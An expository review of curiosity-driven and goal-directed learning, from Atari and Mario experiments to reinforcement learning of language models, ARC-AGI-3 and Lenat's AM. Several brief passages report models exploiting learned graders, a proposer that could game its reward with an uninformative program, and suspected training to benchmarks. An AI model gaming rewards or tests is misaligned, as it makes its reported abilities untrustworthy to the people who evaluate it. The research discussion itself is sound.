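In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded learners only for prediction error in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They measured results by game score but never showed the score to the learners. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because a learner can do well at some games just by trying to stay alive. The learners predicted a compressed description of the next screen rather than every pixel, because pixel errors could come mostly from irrelevant details.

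The curious learners scored more than random play in 75% of the Atari games with the better of two kinds of description, and in 70% with the other, which came from a network with fixed random connections. Random play is a low standard, but the results in Super Mario Bros. were more impressive. A learner that practised in 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses without any reward for doing so.

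Burda and colleagues explain this partly by how people design games. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the familiar wall of bricks, which is easy to predict and therefore unrewarding. So a curious learner is rewarded both for scoring points and for surviving. The learner did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where novelty and points did not go together or the learner explored poorly. Much of the success in other games came from people having designed them to show players something new when they did well.

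None of these games contained a noisy television, so Burda's team tested the effect of one in a maze. They first placed a learner in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the farthest room. A learner without curiosity never found the reward, while one with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and gave the learner an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some learners eventually reached the reward consistently.

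Later researchers tried several ways to keep learners away from noisy televisions. Counting visits works in small grid worlds, but in a world of camera images almost every view is new. Another method ignores features of the image that the learner's actions do not affect, but it fails when the learner has a remote control for the television. *How to Stay Curious* describes a learner that estimates how much of its error comes from unavoidable randomness and subtracts that part.

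In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the learner carried the television with it through a maze and could watch at any time. Random network distillation, a popular method that rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, drew the learner mainly to the television. Adding a memory of earlier surprises helped, but the learner still scored only 0.9 on the task, compared with 0.85 for a learner with no curiosity. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returned to rewarding learning progress, and its method outperformed existing intrinsic rewards on images of digits, in a 3D maze and in Atari games, both with and without added noise.

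### Exploring first and receiving a task later

A high game score is an indirect sign of knowledge. A better test lets a learner explore without a task and then measures how well it does when given one. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 24 intrinsic rewards, building every learner on DreamerV3. The task did not affect where a learner explored or what its world model learned. A separate policy received the task's reward and practised inside the finished world model.

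On 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, a million steps of exploration were enough for many of the intrinsic rewards to match training on the task itself. After a two-legged walker had explored, the same world model supported policies for standing, walking and running. This is good evidence for the usefulness claim in small physical worlds, because the knowledge was useful for goals that had not guided the exploration.

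The results were weaker in Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and combine them into tools. After five million steps, a learner using the best intrinsic reward reached 51% of the performance of one trained on the task. Many rewards for covering as many situations as possible, or for having influence over them, did no better than random exploration.

Keller's team then gave the Craftax learners 500,000 more steps with the task's reward. Each kept its world model and stored experience but started with a new policy. The best of them scored 15.8, while a learner starting from nothing scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best explorer therefore needed about a sixth as much practice at the task, not counting its five million steps of exploration. With those included, exploring first took more steps in total, so it would save experience only if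 the same exploration served several later tasks.

The best reward in that test multiplied two measures of novelty, one relative to the learner's recent experience and the other relative to all its experience. A plain prediction-error reward was among the strongest before the extra practice. No reward was best everywhere, and the ranking depended partly on how the world model represented observations. So a designer who gives a learner only the goal of learning still has to decide how to measure learning, and the right measure depends on the environment.

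Keller and colleagues also found that, in Craftax, policies that had practised longer inside the world model adapted worse to the real game. They suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor at representing the steps needed to get further, so extra practice mostly reinforced what the policy had already learned.

### The alarm world

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines theoretically whether an agent that perfectly maximised its intrinsic reward would gather the most informative experience available.

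They imagined a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting it and playing with it. If the agent inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it does not get that answer, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the display's rule, so playing teaches it nothing about the display. It can hear the alarm in either case.

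Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record of one could stand in for the record of the other. By this test, inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. An agent that inspected could produce a convincing record of playing by generating digits and colours from the known rule and copying down what the alarm did. An agent that played could not produce a convincing record of inspecting, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. The agent would have to guess what inspection would have shown, and in at least one possible world that guess would be wrong at least half the time.

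Several common rewards nevertheless favour playing. After inspection, almost every observation is the same, while the display keeps producing varied observations that the agent has seen less often. Under the count reward that Viteri and colleagues studied, every optimal policy plays if the agent sums its rewards over at least 64 steps. Rewarding surprise gives the same result at every discount rate between 0 and 1, because the display keeps surprising the agent, as in the noisy-television problem. Empowerment also favours playing, because the buttons control which digit appears, giving the agent 1 bit of influence.

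Information gain passes this test. The agent initially thinks the alarm is equally likely to ring or never ring, so inspection provides 1 bit immediately. Its total uncertainty, including when the alarm might ring, is 2 bits. An agent that plays also gains 2 bits on average if it waits for ever, but it gets them later. Any agent that discounts future gains therefore prefers inspection. An agent that did not discount and had no deadline would be indifferent, even though by playing it could never be sure that a silent alarm would stay silent.

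Rewarding an agent for how far its beliefs move is not equivalent to rewarding information gain. In another example, an agent faces 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. Suppose the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities. With the first option, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 fall to 0, for a total change of 1.875. With the second, each bit produces a change of 1, for a total of 3. The agent therefore chooses the option that teaches it less, because that option spreads the learning over several steps. Information gain values the two options correctly, at 4 bits and 3 bits.

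Viteri and colleagues proved that undiscounted total information gain always increases when exploration strictly improves, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. They also constructed a score that does this for any set of worlds, based on how closely a policy's record can reproduce the records of other policies. No general algorithm can calculate that score, so it can serve as a standard for judging other rewards but can't be built into a robot.

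All these results are about policies that maximise a reward exactly, so they do not show what training would produce. A learner in training might inspect the machine by chance and remember the answer, even if its final policy always plays. A learner rewarded for information gain might never find the inspection button, or might estimate its gains badly. This is also why the alarm world does not contradict the good results for prediction error in Craftax and Mario, where a learner could learn most of what surprised it. The alarm world shows that such success depends on most surprises being learnable.

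### How agents set their own goals

A learner can also practise bringing about particular outcomes. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that invent goals and learn to achieve them. They define a goal as a pair

g = (z, R)

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot with a block, z might be a position on the table, and R might give a reward of 1 when the block is within 2 centimetres of it.

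The policy takes z and the robot's observations as input, so one network can learn to pursue many goals. The robot picks a position, tries to move the block there, uses R to check the result, adjusts its policy, and then picks another position. After training, a person can use the skills the robot has learned by supplying a value of z.

As in XLand, the goals have to suit the agent's current ability. Many agents choose goals near the limit of what they have already achieved. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes an agent that predicts its learning progress on each goal and uses the predictions to choose. Its 19,531,250 goals combine grasping or growing with lists of objects, plants, animals and water, and the vast majority are impossible. The experiments used samples of these goals, but even then, an agent that chose at random could spend most of its time on goals it would never achieve.

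That enormous space of goals still came from a short template written by the designers. The agent can choose to grow a particular plant, but it cannot choose to arrange the plants in a row, because the template cannot describe that goal and there is no function to check whether it has been achieved. Designers usually fix the space of goals because a new kind of goal requires both a new description and a new test of success, and a learner without the relevant concepts can supply neither.

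Some robots rely less on their designers for goals because they learn their goal descriptions from images. Such a robot moves at random, trains a network on what its camera sees, has the network generate new images, and then practises making the camera view match them. It can retrain the network on the results, so its range of goals can grow. But every goal is still to make the view match an image, and the designer chose that kind of goal and how to measure the match. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) says of curiosity and self-set goals in general that "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". Language models can describe new goals in words, although those in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) often repeated tasks they had already set themselves.

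### PowerPlay

*POWERPLAY* (2011) introduced Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, a system that can in principle set itself any task whose solution a computer can check. It searches for a new task together with a change to its task-solving program. It accepts the pair only if the changed program can do the new task and all the earlier ones, and the unchanged program cannot do the new task. The search tries pairs that take little computation first, so early tasks are simple and later ones get harder as the program improves. Retesting the old tasks each time prevents forgetting. A new task can also be to make existing solutions simpler or faster.

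In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) ran the method on a small neural network that moved a viewing window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Each new skill was a sequence of movements that ended with the network in a particular internal state. In one eight-hour run on an ordinary PC, the system invented and learned 67 new skills, the longest taking 27 steps, and completed 273 simplifications. A typical task used about 600 of the network's 1,120 connections, but learning a new skill changed fewer than three connections on average, so the network was reusing most of what it had.

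This is a clear case of a system that kept setting itself new problems without forgetting how to solve the old ones. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the skills helped with tasks the system had not set itself, and left that for future work. A skill such as moving a window across a photograph until a network reaches some internal state may be new but not useful.

### A robot tested after free play

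The REAL competition was designed to measure directly how useful a robot's learning is. The robot explores without being given tasks, and the organisers then test it on goals it has never seen. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first competition had 75 subscribers and 6 finalists and proved very hard.

Cartoni, Montella and colleagues describe the test and their own attempts at it in *REAL-X* (2020). A simulated robot arm with a camera stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects. It has about 21 simulated hours to act freely, and nobody gives it rewards or puts back the objects it moves. It then sees 50 pictures of arrangements, one at a time, and has 50 seconds to reproduce each. An object in exactly the right place earns 1 point, and an object 10 centimetres away earns 0.25.

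Their robot, REAL-X, first explored by trying random actions and recording what each one changed. During the test, it searched these records for a sequence of actions that would produce the arrangement in the picture. With one object and a ready-made pushing movement, it scored 0.222, compared with 0.021 for random actions. When it had to control its joints directly, it scored 0.139, compared with 0.038 for random actions. With two objects, it scored only 0.095 even with the ready-made movement, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

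An improved version tried to predict which actions would move something and preferred those. The share of its actions that moved the object rose from about one in six to about half, but its scores rose only to 0.234 with the ready-made movement and 0.149 without it. A robot that left its one object 10 centimetres from the target every time would have scored slightly more. More time would not have helped much, since performance with the pushing movement levelled off after about 8 million of the 15 million time steps. The robot needed new kinds of action. For example, it learned to knock objects off the shelf but never learned to put one on it.

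REAL-X beat random actions in every version of the test, so it learned something useful without a task. But its designers had given it a planner, a method for compressing images and a filter to remove the background. Cartoni and colleagues point out that babies have help that the competition deliberately leaves out, including imitation and teaching.

### Whether any of them kept learning

Calling a learner open-ended implies that its learning never finishes. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended to an observer if, after any point in time, it eventually produces something that the observer regards as new. The process must therefore produce infinitely many different things.

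The definition depends on the observer because novelty is easy to produce. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 would satisfy an observer who regards every number as new. Most people would want new kinds of goals, so Sigaud and colleagues distinguish between agents that draw goals from a single space and agents that also keep generating new spaces. Setting its own goals is not enough for an agent to meet the definition, because it could keep choosing from the same short list. The definition also doesn't require the agent to get better at achieving its goals, which Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

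No experiment can confirm that a system will learn forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many new goals an agent has discovered or mastered over time and checking whether the curve levels off. A flat curve is fairly strong evidence against open-ended learning, but a rising one is weaker evidence for it, since the learner may not have reached its limit yet.

None of the systems described here has been shown to keep learning indefinitely. REAL-X levelled off within its 21 hours. Keller's learners explored for a preset number of steps. PowerPlay was still adding skills, but it keeps every skill it learns, so a network of fixed size would eventually run out of room. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) still describes building agents that can represent, choose and achieve their own goals as "a major open challenge in AI".

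In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, without regard to human needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose agents that set their own goals but let people influence the choice through language, demonstrations and feedback. They compare this to guided play, in which an adult steers a child's discoveries without dictating each step. Education researchers consider guided play more effective than free play or direct instruction.

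## Experiments with pretrained language models given a goal

People can guide a learner through language only if it understands language. A pretrained language model already does when it receives its first goal, and it also knows a lot about mathematics, programming, games and what people tend to want. AlphaZero and DreamerV3 started with random connections, so all their final abilities came from training. To work out what training toward a goal added to a language model's existing knowledge, researchers usually compare the trained model with the base model, the version that has had only pretraining.

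### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also appeared in *Nature*, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. DeepSeek's researchers took a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and gave it the simple goal of getting the right answer. They named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with reasoning followed by a result. A program compared the result with the known answer, or ran the model's code on a set of tests, and gave a reward if it was correct. Answers also earned a reward for putting the reasoning and the result between the required markers. The researchers showed the model no worked solutions and did not restrict the content of its reasoning. They did not use a neural network to grade the answers, because they had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

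The training method, GRPO, scores each answer against the others written for the same question:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the wording of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. Its answers became steadily longer during training. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they "simply provide it with the right incentives" and the model develops the strategies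 by itself.

This is one of the most impressive results in favour of the claim that a goal is enough, but according to the same paper, it also required hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. The paper also reports that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of written reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

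The gains were also uneven. Trained on the original goal, R1-Zero scored 75.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 83.3% on that test after the company added written examples and rewards meant to reflect human preferences.

### Whether the reward adds new abilities

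A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. To distinguish these, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k. They let each model attempt a problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

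Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A on 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 3% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B, whereas the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, the model's success rate on a single attempt at its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

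Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue's team read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that the model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The team's claim that base models already contain the trained models' reasoning has weaker support, because one of the analyses behind it used only two problems.

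These results fit Roitblat's objection that reward selects among actions but cannot create them. By contrast, when Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions, it beat its base model at every value of k.

The reward adds so little partly because of the GRPO formula. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that question, like the learner at the lock without lights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the very questions a model would have to learn from to extend its abilities.

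Their remedy was a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to separate the problems it could barely solve from those it could not solve. They chose 20 problems near that boundary, trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The goal was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the teacher and the choice of problems.

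### Longer training and new procedures

Other researchers replied that Yue's team had tested training runs that were too short or used unsuitable problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) credits ProRL, a project that trained for much longer, with progress on letter puzzles that its base model did badly on. The paper also reports that, on one family of artificial puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never found a complete solution in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 of these puzzles, the model solved all 100 test puzzles.

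It is still hard to know whether such a model invented a method or had learned something like it in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by generating all the pretraining data themselves. Their small model learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if it ended with the right one.

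The model had to write out every step within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary steps did not fit, so it needed shortcuts. For example, it could replace "bae" with "a" without first writing "bc". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after reinforcement learning it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

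Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step and watch how this happened. The model first got better at single steps. After about 5,000 rounds of training it began to combine them, and by about 12,500 rounds the combined steps outnumbered the single ones. It stored shortcuts and reused them on later problems. A model trained only to imitate successful answers improved faster at first, then stalled. Some of those answers contained invalid steps, which it also copied. GRPO also learned from failures, which made steps common in failed answers less likely.

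The result depended heavily on pretraining. In one version, the pretraining data contained as many shortening steps, but fewer of them were consecutive. The model then developed far fewer shortcuts, even though its later goal was the same, so knowing the individual rules was not enough to get started.

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model from Alibaba. The model first learned from examples how to make single simplifications to logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used one shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 out of 9 circuits.

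Several papers from autumn 2026 suggest that ordinary training runs do much less than this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts, though longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studied a model whose score on AIME problems had risen from 10% to 19.32%. When the trained model chose about 4% of the tokens and the base model chose the rest, the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first one or two tokens of an answer can improve a base model's reasoning.

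*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that many gains from outcome RL come from the model finishing its answers within the permitted length. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model completes eight attempts at the problem and gets them all wrong. Few gains met this standard.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Any model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any solution if sampled enough times, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Within realistic limits, training with a reward usually makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. It can also teach the model new procedures, but the clearest cases involved narrow tasks for which the model already had the component skills. Giving a pretrained model a goal therefore helps, but much of what looks like learning from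 the goal is the model using knowledge from pretraining.

### Rewards decided at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed the goal by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so that a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a right answer. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

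*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or became worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. It describes three competing explanations.

The first concerns how GRPO keeps training stable. It stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12% before the limit applies. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. The limit therefore blocks some increases for rare tokens but none for common ones. Random rewards don't favor any behavior, but this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards* argues that Qwen's model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help.

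Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The paper also found that the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only recovered that loss.

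*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues, according to *Checking the Checkers*, that the asymmetry is too small to provide a useful signal and that stronger models from other families can also gain. It suggests that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the question remains open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens. The effect of training with random rewards depended greatly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper concludes that random rewards can help when a model can already produce useful behaviour and the prompt brings it out, because some of the random updates happen to strengthen that behaviour.

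Improvement after a model receives a goal does not show that the model learned anything from it. A fair experiment has to include a run with random rewards and use problems written after the model's training data was collected.

### A model that sets its own problems

DeepSeek's researchers still had to supply the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement too. They had one language model both propose problems and solve them, and used a program that runs Python code to check its work.

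Every problem has three parts: a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The model can practise working out the output from the program and the input, finding an input that makes the program output 7, or writing the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

In each round, the model first sees a few of its earlier problems and proposes a different one. Python runs the proposed program and rejects it if it fails, uses forbidden functions or gives different outputs when run twice. The output of an accepted program becomes the correct answer, so nobody has to write one. The model then attempts the problem several times, and Python checks its answers. A correct answer earns the model a reward of 1 as a solver. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, its reward as a proposer is

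0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Training then updates the same network for both roles, and the next round begins. Answers that are wrong or badly formatted also incur penalties.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, raised its average from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its overall average was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people.

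This seems close to a system that needs only a goal, and the model improved at mathematics even though it practised only on code. But it belongs to the same Qwen family as the models in the random-reward experiments, so some of that gain may have come from knowledge it already had. A Llama model trained in the same way improved its overall average only from 16.0% to 19.2%. It also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found worrying.

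Larger models improved more overall, by 5.7 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like those they practised, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off. A learner that runs out of capacity stops improving, even if its training loop could run forever.

Another weakness is that the proposer's reward, which is meant to favour problems of moderate difficulty, is highest for problems that the solver almost always fails. The proposer could also write a program that scrambles a large number and reports only whether the result is odd. The solver would guess correctly about half the time, so the proposer would keep earning a reward of about 0.5 even though the solver had almost nothing to learn. Running each program twice excludes truly random outputs, but this program gives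 the same output each time, so it can still have the same effect as a noisy television.

Removing the code runner creates a more serious problem. In R-Zero, a related system that Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model proposes mathematics problems and another, the solver, treats its own most frequent answer as correct. As the problems became harder, that answer was wrong more often, so the solver increasingly trained on its own mistakes. Absolute Zero avoids this by checking answers with Python, whose output does not depend on the model's own answers. This limits its self-improvement to subjects where a program can check the answers.

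### Letting a language model choose what to learn

Neither solvability nor learning progress measures whether a skill is worth having. A learner could make steady progress on collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four, without acquiring a new skill. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues addressed this problem with OMNI, which uses a language model to pick out interesting tasks given what the learner can already do. OMNI combines this selection with a measure of learning progress, so the learner practises tasks that are both learnable and worthwhile by roughly human standards.

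Voyager, also from 2023, uses a language model to play Minecraft. The model proposes the next task to suit the character's possessions and surroundings, writes a program to carry it out, and revises the program if it fails. Voyager saves successful programs in a library and retrieves them when a later task looks similar. It can therefore accumulate skills without changing the language model's weights, and older skills remain in the library when it adds new ones.

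Designers of earlier learners with self-set goals had to write out the space of possible goals in advance. Both systems ease this problem because a language model can describe a new goal in words and, to some extent, why a person might care about it. This supports the usefulness claim, but it is weaker evidence for the sufficiency claim, because the model's criteria for what is worth learning come from human writing. Voyager's model was trained on text about Minecraft before it played, whereas DreamerV3 had to learn the game's rules from its screen.

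Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, raise a different objection to Voyager. Voyager stores what worked, but no part of it predicts how the game will respond and then checks the prediction. It therefore cannot choose an action in order to improve its understanding of the game.

### ARC-AGI-3

Voyager's knowledge of Minecraft would be little help in a game that nobody had written about. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, built such games for its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a square. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

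*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that players are "never told the objective nor provided instructions", but the prompt for AI models includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." A model receives this very general goal and has to discover what winning means in each game. This comes closer than most experiments to testing whether an initial goal is enough, although the sentence helps only a learner that already knows what a game is and would mean nothing to a network with random connections.

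The score measures how quickly a player learns. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The human standard comes from a middling performance among those who finished a level, so it is demanding but not exceptional.

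In March 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a person. A model that finished every level just before that limit would have scored 4%, so the leading models failed to complete most of the levels that mattered.

These scores cover only the models that the foundation tested when it released the benchmark, and it tested them without special software around them.

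Such software can greatly increase a model's score. In one early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with software from a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that software. Scores without such software are therefore better evidence of what a model can learn by itself.

Even that kind of score could partly reflect practice. The foundation warned that developers could train models on many similar games, and it suspected that something like this had happened with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, had used the correct colour names for an ARC puzzle although its prompt contained only numbers. But the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice would help only if it produced a fairly general skill at learning new games.

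### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that language-model agents explore without curiosity. An agent's weights are fixed while it works. Its actions vary because it draws them at random from a range of likely outputs and because its context, the text it can currently process, keeps growing. They call this stochastic exploration and reserve "curious" for systems that meet the first four conditions below. Open-ended curiosity also requires the fifth.

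| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions during the task because of what it observes | See whether its errors fall more than those of an agent without the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for what they will reveal | Offer actions of similar value to the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one |
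| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned once its context is gone | Clear the context but leave any other memory, then test its predictions |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself which questions to ask | None |

For example, an agent studying a new material might generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its context. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment that best separates them, and use the result to revise its beliefs and choose the next experiment. The difference matters when experiments are expensive.

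Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's learning from its context can satisfy the first two conditions. They argue that it does not satisfy the third, because the model acts to complete the task, not to improve its predictions. They also argue that it does not satisfy the fourth, because what the model learns is lost when the context ends.

Their argument about the third condition is hasty. AIXI also follows a fixed formula and learns only from a growing history, yet it explores when doing so is likely to increase its reward. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent a system from exploring deliberately, and neither does having a task. A language model might have learned a similar procedure in training. Amayuelas and colleagues allow for this possibility, and say that when nobody can inspect the relevant computation, we should conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated".

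ARC-AGI-3 could provide evidence on whether a general learner needs only an initial goal to start learning autonomously. Completing levels would not be enough, though, because a program can complete many of them without learning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that kept a map of the screens it had seen and tried actions systematically. On an early version of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and did far better than the language models of the time.

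Efficiency is harder to explain in that way. Random play almost never solves levels beyond the easy opening ones, and trying everything in turn wastes actions, which sharply lowers the squared score. To score highly, a model would have to predict how a new game works, revise those predictions quickly and waste few moves. A high score would therefore be good evidence for the first two conditions and suggestive evidence for the third. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a model might choose good moves by recognising resemblances to games it knows, without considering what each move would reveal. The scores from March 2026 were far too low to provide such evidence.

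Researchers could settle this by offering models equally useful moves that differ in how informative they are, as Amayuelas and colleagues propose. Records of human play would provide a comparison. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects the spoken thoughts of people playing ARC-AGI-3, which can show whether they made a move to test an idea or to reach a goal they had already identified.

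The benchmark cannot provide evidence for the last two conditions. The foundation chooses the games and tells the model to win, so the model never has to decide what is worth investigating. The model can also score highly without retaining anything after a game ends. Unless other software saves what it learned, it starts the next game with the same weights and no information from the last one.

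## Case reports of systems left to learn for long periods

A system that keeps learning for months has to find new things to learn, keep what it has learned and recover from its mistakes. Since the 1970s, researchers have left several learning systems running, some for an hour or two and one for more than seven years. Most of the evidence comes from reports on single systems by the people who built them.

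### AM and the search for interesting concepts

In *AM*, Douglas Lenat (1976) described a program that explored elementary mathematics. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging ideas. The starting concepts did not include numbers. Each concept had about 25 slots for things such as its definition, examples and generalisations. Most slots started blank, and all AM did was fill them in.

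AM used heuristics to propose tasks and attach reasons to them, and it always worked on the task with the best reasons. In one case it looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic was to weaken any test that almost everything fails, so AM replaced equality with a looser test, whether the two sets had the same length, which was a first step towards numbers. Another heuristic was to look at items for which a function gives an extreme result. For the function that counts a number's divisors, these items include the primes, which have the fewest.

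AM had a goal in the sense used here, although Lenat wrote that it had none. Some of its heuristics scored how interesting each concept was, and the scores determined what AM did next. A concept's score slowly fell unless it led to something interesting.

AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them reasonable, about two dozen significant, including multiplication and prime numbers, and 60 or 70 worthless. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It spent time on numbers with unusually many divisors, and Lenat thought this was a waste until the numbers proved interesting. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied the same numbers in 1915.

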